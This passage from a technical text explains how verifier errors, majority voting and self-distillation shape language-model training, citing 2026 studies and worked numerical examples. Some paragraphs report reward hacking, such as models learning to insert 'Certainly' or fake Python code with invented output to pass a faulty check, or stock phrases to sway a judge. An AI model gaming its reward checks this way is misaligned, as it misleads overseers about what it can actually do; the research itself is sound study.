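where $V(x,y)$ is the probability that the check accepts answer $y$. If right answers pass with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $e$, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $t/e$. Compared with the two-answer loop described earlier, the check adds $\log(t/e)$ of external evidence per round, and the learner's own habits no longer count twice. With $t$ at 100 per cent and $e$ at 5 per cent, the assistant's share of right answers rises from 40 to 93 per cent in one round.

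Training also copies everything else in the accepted answers. In the earlier example, the assistant usually recommends a payroll program when it gets the sum right. Selecting answers with a perfect check on the total therefore raises the share of answers that contain the recommendation from 44 to 80 per cent in one round.

### What the check lets through

A check with a low error rate can still fill the training set with errors. Let $a$ be the solve rate, the share of the learner's answers that are right, and suppose that every right answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

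$$\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a + (1-a)\,e}$$

Suppose the check accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so $e$ is 5 per cent. About 5 per cent of the accepted answers are then wrong for a question the learner solves half the time, and 31 per cent for one it solves a tenth of the time. If the learner solves a question in 1 per cent of attempts, 10,000 attempts produce 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The check accepts 495 of the wrong answers, so 83 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

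Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested whether checking only final answers accepts more faulty solutions on harder problems. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from. They rejected 28 per cent of the solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35 per cent for three or four attempts, and 49 per cent for five to eight.

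Two language models that judged larger samples also rejected more solutions in the harder groups, but their rejection rates were only about a quarter to a half of the human experts'. The program had already checked each final answer against the reference, so many of the rejected solutions probably reached the right number by unsound reasoning. A developer who cares only about final answers might call these solutions correct, but the program's check misses errors that matter to one who wants the model to learn sound reasoning.

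More attempts per problem bring in more of these doubtful solutions, but the effect on training was mixed. Rao and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With a Llama model, 16 attempts per problem produced three times as many pairs as two attempts, but the final average test score was slightly lower (20.7 per cent against 21.7). With two Qwen models, 16 attempts led to slightly better results than two.

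They also replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0". With 16 attempts, the Llama model found a solution that matched the false reference 28 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent with two. After four rounds, it still scored higher with 16 attempts (19.1 per cent) than with two (12.7 per cent). The extra attempts let in many more errors but also supplied about four times as many training pairs.

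### Errors that fade and errors that stay

Whether an accepted error persists in later rounds depends on how the check fails. Suppose again that the learner solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts and the check accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers. If the check errs at random, a wrong answer that passes once will usually fail the next time, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20. The check might instead always accept one particular mistake, which makes up 5 per cent of the wrong answers.

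| Share of right answers (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check errs at random | 1 | 17 | 80 | 99 |
| The check always accepts one mistake | 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

An audit of the first round would find that 83 per cent of accepted answers were wrong in both cases. In the second case, every answer the learner now writes passes the check, so further rounds change nothing. This is lock-in, a state in which the same loop can no longer remove an error.

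Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result about random errors for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method also rewards answers that pass an automatic check, but it pushes down the answers that fail as well. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, then on average

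$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \text{(share of right answers accepted)} - \text{(share of wrong answers accepted)}$$

Here $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers disappear over time if $J$ is positive and become dominant if it is negative. Rad and colleagues injected random errors into the tests for Python programming problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model switched from learning to unlearning at about $J=0$, as predicted. In theory, a positive $J$ affects only the speed of learning, but training has to stop at some point, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that models trained with $J$ at 0.3 finished with about 15 or 16 per cent of answers correct, compared with 21 per cent for an error-free check.

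Errors that the learner can trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the check on their answers. Rejecting some right answers, even systematically, mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the check accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled because near misses earned the same reward as exact answers.

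In two further tests, the check accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly, so accuracy rose but levelled off too early. With "python", the model started to write imitation computer code and invent the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 86 per cent with a clean check, 64 per cent with "Certainly" and under 1 per cent with "python".

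The share of wrong answers the check accepted before training did not predict these outcomes. A fault that rarely appears at first can still cause a collapse if the learner occasionally triggers it and gains by doing so. A version of the fault that accepted the word only half the time did not cause a collapse, because the learner gained too little from it.

The checks that developers use can both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Programs that compare final answers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong one, but in one audit 38.5 per cent of the answers they had rejected were right. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, tend instead to accept programs that are wrong. Language models used as judges also often accept wrong answers. On a set of competition problems, one accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers and 84 per cent of right ones. At those rates, 29 per cent of accepted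 answers would be wrong if half of all answers were right, and 78 per cent would be wrong if one in ten were right.

Learners also find such faults when nobody has planted them. After training against a judge that was easily swayed by stock opening phrases, one model wrote "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its outputs.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker nearly eliminates false positives. The best-known one, Lean, is a programming language in which a proof is a program, and a small kernel verifies every step. If $e$ is zero, the formula implies that no accepted answer is wrong, even for a problem the learner solves once in a million attempts.

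But the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. Suppose a translator types Eliza's overtime multiplier as 2.2 instead of 1.2. A proof that she earns $510 is then valid, and expert iteration will reinforce it in every round. *Checking the Checkers* reports 4,833 issues from an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove. The risk is greater when a model does the translation. One system that translated answers into Lean before proving them was right in 84.5 per cent of the cases it accepted.

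### Answers the learner never writes

Even a perfect check can only choose among the answers the learner writes. Suppose a right answer appears once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts will include a right answer about 6 per cent of the time. With $e$ at 5 per cent, a batch of that size will include at least one wrong answer that the check accepts 96 per cent of the time, so the learner will usually get only wrong examples for that question. With a perfect check it will usually get none, and most of the training set will come from questions it can already answer.

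In Rad and colleagues' equation, $p=1$ is a fixed point, so a learner that never gives a right answer will never start giving one. Their analysis also predicts that, among several right answers, training eventually favours whichever was most likely at the start. A real network gives every possible answer some probability, but an answer that is never sampled earns no reward, so only training on other questions can make it more likely.

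Giving a model more attempts doesn't always let it solve more problems. In *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs solved 10 of 660 university competition problems with 64 attempts at each, and still only 10 with 256. The researchers therefore trained it to repair its failed proofs. They gave it a failed proof with Lean's error messages and asked for a corrected version. If that version also failed, the model could repair it again. Each repair starts from a different failed attempt, so a chain of repairs can reach proofs that the model would hardly ever write from scratch.

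Three kinds of error message accounted for about half of the failures on an easier benchmark, which suggests that learning to repair one proof can help with many others. After initial training on repairs, the researchers used expert iteration, keeping the chains that ended in a valid proof. The repaired proofs came from the learner's own attempts, but another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations in the first training examples. The finished system solved more competition problems than any published model of similar size with a comparable number of attempts.

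Learning a correct answer also requires a larger change to the policy when the learner rarely produces that answer. Rao and colleagues derive a lower bound on this change, measured as KL divergence. Raising an answer's probability to 90 per cent requires a divergence of at least 0.37 if it starts at 1 in 2, and at least 2.2 if it starts at 1 in 16. A large update aimed at one hard question can disturb the learner's answers to others.

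### Letting the majority decide

Many questions have no answer key. Majority voting uses the learner's most common answer instead. The learner answers the question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer is $460, and in eight attempts the assistant answers $510 five times, $460 twice and $560 once. $510 wins the vote, so the five $510 answers get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Only the $560 answer gets the correct reward, and only by accident. The other seven rewards are wrong, so the average error is 0.875.

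A softer rule rewards each answer by its share of the vote. The five answers of 510 then get 0.625 each, the two of 460 get 0.25 each and the one of 560 gets 0.125. The average error falls to 0.594, but 510 still gets the highest reward. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which leaves each answer of 510 with almost the same advantage under both rules, +0.77 under the hard one and +0.76 under the soft one. The advantage of the right answer, 460, rises from −1.29 to −1.07 under the soft rule, but it is still negative, so training still makes that answer less likely.

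More votes help only if the learner is usually right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If the learner is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ votes fail to pick its more probable answer is at most $\exp(-2m(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2})^2)$. If the assistant is right 40 per cent of the time, the right answer wins a majority of eight answers 17 per cent of the time, but a majority of 100 answers less than 2 per cent of the time, so extra votes make it less likely that a chance majority could correct the assistant.

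He and colleagues work out that each exact round of training with a KL penalty multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, because that answer always leads by 1 point of reward. With $\beta=1$, the share of 510 rises from 60 per cent to 80, 92 and then 97. They prove that the learner converges on its first majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and each update makes that answer more likely. Training raises the log-odds by the same amount whether the majority is narrow or wide. The self-rewarding loop described earlier rewards an answer's log-probability instead, so it barely moves a learner that is close to evenly split. One advantage of voting over that loop is that it counts totals rather than sentences, so a right answer doesn't lose support when the learner words it in several ways.

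### How long voting keeps helping

Voting works well at first because when most of a model's answers to a question agree, that answer is often right. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either majority votes or the true answers as the reward. Early on, training on votes matched or beat training on the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the model trained on votes gave the same answer to a question more often, but its accuracy fell.

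He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of votes, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The test used one small model, so larger ones may last longer. They attribute the timing of the collapse mainly to how well the starting model's confidence matches its accuracy.

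Some methods reward confidence directly instead of counting votes. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from all being equal. Of the five rewards that He and colleagues compared, models trained with self-certainty and voting declined most slowly. The others soon led to the overly short or repetitive answers described earlier. Training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preference was wrong on every problem, because the changes to the model stayed more local. Voting may therefore be safer for adapting a model to a narrow task than for long general training.

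A model's average accuracy can also rise while it solves fewer distinct problems. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on integer arithmetic in which training with voting raised a small model's average accuracy from 41.5 to 57.4 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89 to 60 per cent. With true answers as the reward, that share rose to 95.5 per cent.

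So on at least 29 of every 100 problems, a right answer that used to appear within 16 attempts no longer did. A developer who then switched to a perfect check with the same number of attempts would find little or nothing to reward on those problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure, in which a wrong consensus reinforces itself. The remedies it lists include checking answers with outside tools, giving confident votes more weight and introducing hard problems gradually.

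### Which wrong rewards do the most harm

Tan and colleagues used three measures to look for the cause of the decline. The first, reward noise, is the average gap between the reward an answer gets and the reward it deserves. This is the error calculated above for the group of eight. The second, self-feedback bias, measures how closely the rewards match those the learner would have given itself. It equals 1 minus the average difference between the two, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when a learner votes on its own answers.

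The third is symmetry bias, which shows whether errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or withholding rewards from right ones. It divides the missing reward by the undeserved reward and subtracts the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative value means too much undeserved reward. In the group of eight, the ratio is 2/5 and random errors would give 2/6, so the value is slightly positive even though most of the faulty rewards went to wrong answers. A single group can therefore differ from the trend over a whole run, which was towards undeserved rewards in their experiments.

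To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues started with true rewards for arithmetic problems and added errors in a controlled way. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and high levels caused collapse. At a fixed noise level, final accuracy was lower when more of the errors rewarded wrong answers. Stronger self-feedback helped on questions where the majority answer was right and hurt where it was wrong.

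They then took ordinary majority voting and corrected some of its rewards during training.

| Correction to the voting rewards | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of undeserved rewards removed | 66.6 |
| 30% of undeserved rewards removed | 75.4 |
| 50% of undeserved rewards removed | 83.1 |
| All undeserved rewards removed | 96.0 |
| All missing rewards restored | 74.8 |

Part of this difference may reflect how many errors there were of each kind, since a wrong majority usually contains more answers than the right minority. But the group of eight shows why undeserved rewards do more damage than missing ones, and why it is safer to learn nothing from a group with a wrong majority than to reward every plausible answer in it. Removing only the rewards for 510 leaves all eight answers with 0, so GRPO makes no change. Restoring the rewards for 460 while keeping those for 510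 gives seven answers a reward of 1, so training promotes the wrong total as strongly as the right one.

### Pooling several learners

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues let several learners vote together. In their main experiment, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on different halves of the problems, so that the copies gradually diverged. Each copy wrote eight answers to each problem, and all sixteen answers determined the rewards. When the copies agreed confidently, the reward was close to the hard vote. When they disagreed, the reward moved towards each answer's share of the vote, and the method trained on fewer of the majority's answers. Tan and colleagues then merged the copies into one model.

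The table gives results on six sets of competition problems. Co-rewarding, the best earlier method in the comparison, also takes votes on a rephrased version of each question.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Language model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
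| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Pooled copies | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

In relative terms, pooling was 6.2 per cent better than the best self-rewarding method and 3.6 per cent worse than training on true answers. On the arithmetic problems it fell much further behind training on true answers, reaching 71.5 per cent against 93.2. Rewarding each answer's share of the vote did worse than simple majority voting on both tasks, despite the lower error calculated for the group of eight.

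Pooling also reduced the loss of right answers but didn't prevent it. On the competition problems, the share solved at least once in eight attempts ended two points below that of the untrained model. On arithmetic, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89 to 76 per cent, compared with 60 per cent after training on a single learner's votes.

The method depends on the two copies making different mistakes, but both start from the same model. Tan and colleagues found that the pooled vote was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 percentage points at the start of training, 4.9 points 40 per cent of the way through, and 2.1 points at the end. When the pooled majority was wrong, the average error in the rewards used for training was still about 50 per cent.

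Unrelated models might give more independent votes, though perhaps not many more. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of nine leading language models used as judges. Their mistakes overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

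## Self-distillation: the learner as its own teacher

Pooling the votes of several copies of a model helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Self-distillation gets a second set of predictions from a single model by adding text to its prompt. The learner is given only the question, while the teacher, which is the same network, is also given extra text such as a worked solution.

In each step of training, the learner writes an answer. The teacher only processes this answer, giving its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the pay assistant is about to write 2.2 as Eliza's overtime multiplier, a teacher with the correct solution in its prompt will usually favour 1.2, and training moves the learner towards 1.2. The answers come from the current learner, so the data are on-policy. Every token also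 gets its own correction, whereas expert iteration keeps or discards whole answers.

### A reward from two prompts

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this method to learn from demonstrations, and show that it is also a form of IRL. They start from the reward that would account for a round of training with a KL penalty, which, as before, is $r = \beta\left(\log\pi_{k+1} - \log\pi_k\right)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\pi_{k+1}$ the policy after the round. The later policy doesn't exist yet, so Shenfeld and colleagues substitute the current model with a demonstration $c$ in its prompt:

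$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \approx \pi_k(y \mid x, c)$$

They call this the in-context assumption, after in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Dropping $\beta$ and the constant leaves

$$r(x,y,c) = \log\pi_k(y \mid x,c) - \log\pi_k(y \mid x)$$

The reward for an answer is its log-probability with the demonstration minus its log-probability without it. A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over tokens, so the reward splits into one reward per token.

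To train on this reward, the policy gradient method multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability and averages over the learner's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x,c)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is exactly the step that reduces the KL divergence from the learner to the teacher, with the teacher held fixed, so imitating the teacher and maximising the recovered reward are the same update.

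Suppose the demonstration raises the assistant's share of right answers from 40 to 95 per cent. The reward for 460 is then $\log(0.95/0.40)$, or 0.87, and the reward for 510 is $\log(0.05/0.60)$, or −2.48. As the learner improves, its log-probabilities change and both rewards move towards zero, which they reach when it gives 460 in 95 per cent of its answers. If the rewards stayed at their starting values, training without a penalty would push the learner to 100 per cent.

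The practical version departs from this derivation by minimising forward KL, the divergence from the teacher to the learner, instead of reverse KL, the divergence from the learner to the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL.

### Testing the in-context assumption

Apart from the in-context assumption, the derivation is algebra. The assumption requires the teacher to earn about as much reward as the best policy and to stay about as close to the current learner as that policy does. Closeness matters because the KL penalty selects, among the policies that earn the highest reward, the one closest to the learner.

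Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions by giving a 7-billion-parameter model a description of a software tool and a user's request, and asking it to write the correct command. The model got 42 per cent right without demonstrations and 100 per cent with a demonstration for each request. They also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

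The teacher could have earned its perfect score by copying, because each demonstration contained the right command. Reading the explanations helps to rule this out, but a teacher that started from the known command and then wrote a sensible justification would also pass. The second measurement shows that the teacher was closer to the original model than one alternative was, but it doesn't rule out an even closer policy that would have done equally well.

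The training results are stronger evidence that the method is useful. When one model learned science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89 per cent of direct questions fully correctly and 98 per cent of questions that used the facts indirectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, both figures were 80 per cent.

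The gains also persisted when Shenfeld and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded. Sharpening alone would not have produced this, so the demonstrations had added something.

Results depended on how well the model could use a demonstration. On the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points. Training took about four times as long. Learners also picked up irrelevant habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of training suppressed the habit, which Shenfeld and colleagues describe as a heuristic fix.

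Researchers still disagree about whether a model forgets less under self-distillation than under reinforcement learning. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, Robert and Qader (2026) cite one study in which self-distillation led to more forgetting over a sequence of tasks and another in which it led to less after a single task.

### Error messages and the learner's own successes

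Demonstrations are not the only possible extra text. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the teacher feedback $f$ on the learner's attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed. They arrive at the same log-ratio from reinforcement learning, where an advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Their advantage for a possible next token $v$ is

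$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a short program to list the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gave a lower probability to the few tokens that had included $n$ and left the others almost unchanged. It located the mistake without seeing a corrected program.

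On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many answers. Expert iteration has nothing to train on until the learner first succeeds, but this method can learn from an error message before then. On problems that the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts, it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as simple resampling.

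When a task returns only a pass or a fail, as many do, Hübotter and colleagues show the teacher a passing attempt as the correct solution. Over five groups of science and tool-use tasks and two models, average accuracy was 70.2 per cent, against 66.6 for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology after five hours of training. The external evidence is no richer than in expert iteration, since it is only whether each attempt passed the check. The teacher just distributes that result over the tokens. If the check wrongly accepted 510, the teacher would be given 510 as the correct solution and would mark down attempts that led to 460.

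Choosing the model answer from the learner's own successes can also narrow the range of approaches the learner uses. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. A randomly chosen success usually follows the learner's most common approach, so the teacher rewards that approach more than rarer ones that also work.

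### A teacher that doesn't need to hesitate

Someone who has read the solution can write a correct answer without wondering whether it is right. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved in an eighth to a half of its attempts, and counted occurrences of ten words that usually signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

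| Extra text in the prompt | Score (%) | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of words of doubt also fell, from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens, so the drop in their number isn't only due to shorter answers.

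Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 answers, one written without help and the other with access to the full solution. The first set lowered accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, while the second lowered it to 20.2 per cent. Every answer in both sets was correct, so checking the final answers could not have distinguished the harmful set from the harmless one.

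In that experiment, the learner was trained on answers the informed model had written. When the learner wrote the answers and the teacher scored them, giving the teacher the full solution still reduced accuracy on AIME24 by about 40 per cent, whereas GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. To test whether using fewer of the ten words lowers accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO training. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in other ways too, because it discouraged the words wherever they appeared, but the result supports the idea that expressing doubt helps the model find its mistakes.

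The in-context assumption goes wrong because the teacher can be close to the best policy for a model that has the solution, but the learner will have to work without it. Suppose that at some point the learner writes "wait" with a probability of 5 per cent and the informed teacher with a probability of 0.5 per cent. The recovered reward for "wait" is then $\log(0.1)$, or about −2.3, even if stopping to check is exactly what a model without the solution should do. Interpreting this reward as an objective mistakes a difference in knowledge for a difference in aims.

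Kim and colleagues suggest that the method worked so well for Hübotter and colleagues because the range of tasks was narrow. The chemistry questions came from six types of problem, and the same 131 programming problems served for both training and testing. Kim and colleagues trained on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on different ones. With up to 128 training problems, self-distillation learned quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 it fell behind GRPO, and its accuracy on unseen competition problems suffered however many problems it trained on. Hesitation, which a learner can skip on familiar problems, matters more on new ones.

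### Does the reward measure progress towards the right answer?

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, ask when these token rewards can stand in for a token's value, the chance of a right final answer if the learner writes that token and then continues as usual. Putting the tokens in the right order isn't enough. If three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the order is right but training puts too much weight on the last. For every small change in the policy to get credit in proportion to its benefit, the reward $d$ must be a straight-line function of the value $Q$ at each point $s$ in the answer:

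$$d(s,v) = \omega_0(s) + \omega_1(s)\,Q(s,v), \qquad \omega_1(s) > 0$$

In one ideal case the log-ratio at least gets the order right. Let $q_1(v \mid s)$ be the probability of token $v$ among answers that will turn out right, and $q_0(v \mid s)$ the same among answers that will turn out wrong. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{q_0(v \mid s)} = \text{log-odds of success after } v \;-\; \text{log-odds of success before } v$$

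A token that raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent gets a reward of 1.79. The in-context assumption works equally well in this ideal case. A teacher conditioned only on the answer being right would follow the learner's own policy restricted to right answers, the same policy that expert iteration with a perfect check produces. But a worked solution also conveys a particular method, notation and length, and each of these can change the teacher's probabilities.

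Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether the reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones in practice. A 20-billion-parameter learner attempted competition problems, and another language model read each attempt and wrote one helpful and one misleading explanation. The reward for each token was the difference between the learner's log-probabilities for that token with each explanation in the prompt. Averaged over an answer, the reward scored 0.505 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Training only on whether final answers were right reached 64.2 per cent on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Adding the token reward in five different ways lowered the score to between 24.2 and 33.9 per cent.

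The explanations did contain useful information, because a separate judge given the same material picked the better of two solutions about 94 per cent of the time. But the learner's token probabilities didn't yield a useful reward. This may be partly due to the wording, since some of the numbers were hidden in the helpful explanations but stated in the misleading ones.

An explanation of a particular attempt can also match that attempt's wording whether or not the attempt is right. When Nguyen and colleagues used explanations of other attempts at the same problem, the reward still had no stable relation to correctness.

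Biology questions gave a very different result. An 8-billion-parameter model whose teacher saw only the correct answer improved from 31.5 to 58.3 per cent on 50 new questions, or from 26.3 to 54.3 per cent when it reasoned at length first. The reward separated right from wrong answers with values of 0.92 and 0.81. Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring this separation as a first check before training. The check needs few resources, but the evidence that it predicts success comes from two settings that differ in model, subject and extra text.

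### What evidence the extra text supplies

The IRL reading implies that the teacher gets its objective for a problem from the solution to that problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the teacher a solution to a different problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

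| What the teacher saw besides the question | Accuracy on AIME24 (%) |
|---|---|
| (Original model, no training) | 23.2 |
| Nothing | 1.2 |
| The correct final answer | 18.7 |
| The correct solution | 30.8 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5 |
| One fixed algebra solution | 35.8 |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 |

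The correct solution was no more useful than a solution to another problem, and an error in that other solution did no visible harm. With an 8-billion-parameter model, other problems' solutions did much better than the correct one, 55.8 per cent against 45.0. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the main result appeared with three model sizes and three sets of competition problems. It suggests that much of the gain comes from a way of working that the model already had and that any substantial mathematical solution brings out.

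In theory, training with no extra text should change nothing, because an exact copy of the learner with the same prompt would give every token a reward of zero. The collapse to 1.2 per cent in that row must therefore come from practical details such as the wording of the prompt or the approximate loss.

These findings don't extend to facts the model has never seen. Shenfeld and colleagues' model could not have learned about recent disasters from a description of other events. On that task, strict accuracy depended heavily on the teacher's extra text, falling from 89 to 75 per cent when the teacher saw the article without the answer.

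The kinds of extra text therefore differ in how much external evidence they add to the loop and in which blind spots they bring.

| Extra text | Evidence about the right answer | Blind spot it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration or reference solution | The answer and one way to reach it | Mistakes and habits of whoever wrote it |
| Final answer alone | The answer, but no method | Unsound reasoning that ends in the right place |
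| Error message or failed test | What went wrong, as far as the tests can detect it | Anything the tests don't cover |
| The learner's own accepted attempt | Only that a check accepted it | Wrong answers the check lets through |
| Another model's critique | That model's judgement | The critic's own errors |
| Solution to a different problem | None | Whatever the learner gets wrong on this problem |

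Giving a teacher more information about the answer doesn't always make it teach better. Robert and Qader propose that extra text for the teacher is safe if the learner could work out its content unaided at test time, and harmful if the learner has to assume or memorise it. They rank the final answer as the riskiest, full solutions next, and plans, hints and error feedback as safer. In one experiment they cite, a stronger model taught a weaker one, which scored 71.3 per cent on a test when the extra text was step-by-step hints, 63.0 when there was no extra text, and 59.5 when it was the bare answer.

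They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking, and biology is a clear exception, because the bare answer worked well there. A learner may be able to supply the missing steps itself when the type of question is familiar.

### Teachers that follow the learner's mistakes

The teacher has the solution in its prompt, but it must continue whatever the learner has already written. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean geometry problem in which the learner repeatedly wrote that a dodecagon has 10 sides. The first two times, the teacher's most likely digit would have changed this to 12. The third time, at token 314, the teacher's most likely digit also gave 10, although the reference solution was still in its prompt.

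Cho and colleagues call this teacher drift. To measure it, they took problems that the teacher solved on its own but the learner got wrong, and had the teacher finish the learner's answer from different points. The more of the faulty answer the teacher was given, the less often it reached the right result. They also tracked the average ratio between the teacher's and the learner's probabilities for the learner's tokens. The ratio moved towards 1 as answers grew longer, and did so earlier in languages with less training data, such as Swahili and Telugu.

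When the ratio is 1, the reward is zero. In the pay assistant's case, a teacher might strongly penalize the first use of $110 for overtime, but hardly penalize it at all once the assistant has used that figure in several lines of working. The external evidence is still in the prompt, but it no longer affects the reward when the assistant most needs correcting.

Answer length alone doesn't explain this. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) ran a similar test on both right and wrong answers. As the teacher continued from later points, its accuracy fell on wrong answers but stayed steady or improved on right ones.

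Both groups respond by training on only the early part of a doubtful answer. Cho and colleagues cut the answer where the probability ratio stays close to 1 for several tokens in a row. They then have the teacher finish it, and train on the early part only if the teacher reaches the right result. On hard problems in ten languages, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 25.1 per cent, 2.6 points above the best earlier method. Two smaller models gained between one and two points.

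Wang and colleagues also change the form of the loss. With forward KL, a token's advantage is the teacher's probability divided by the learner's, minus 1. With reverse KL, it is the logarithm of that ratio. If the teacher gives 510 a probability of 5 per cent and the learner gives it 60 per cent, the advantage is −0.92 with forward KL and −2.48 with reverse KL. For 460, at 95 and 40 per cent, the advantages are +1.38 and +0.87. Forward KL therefore gives larger rewards and smaller penalties, so Wang and colleagues use it for right answers and use reverse KL for the early part of wrong ones.

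Each remedy needs the right answer, so it uses external evidence a second time to decide where the teacher's guidance is useful. Cho and colleagues froze their teacher throughout training, so this kind of drift happens within a single answer and doesn't require the teacher's weights to change.

### Fixed, slowly moving and shared teachers

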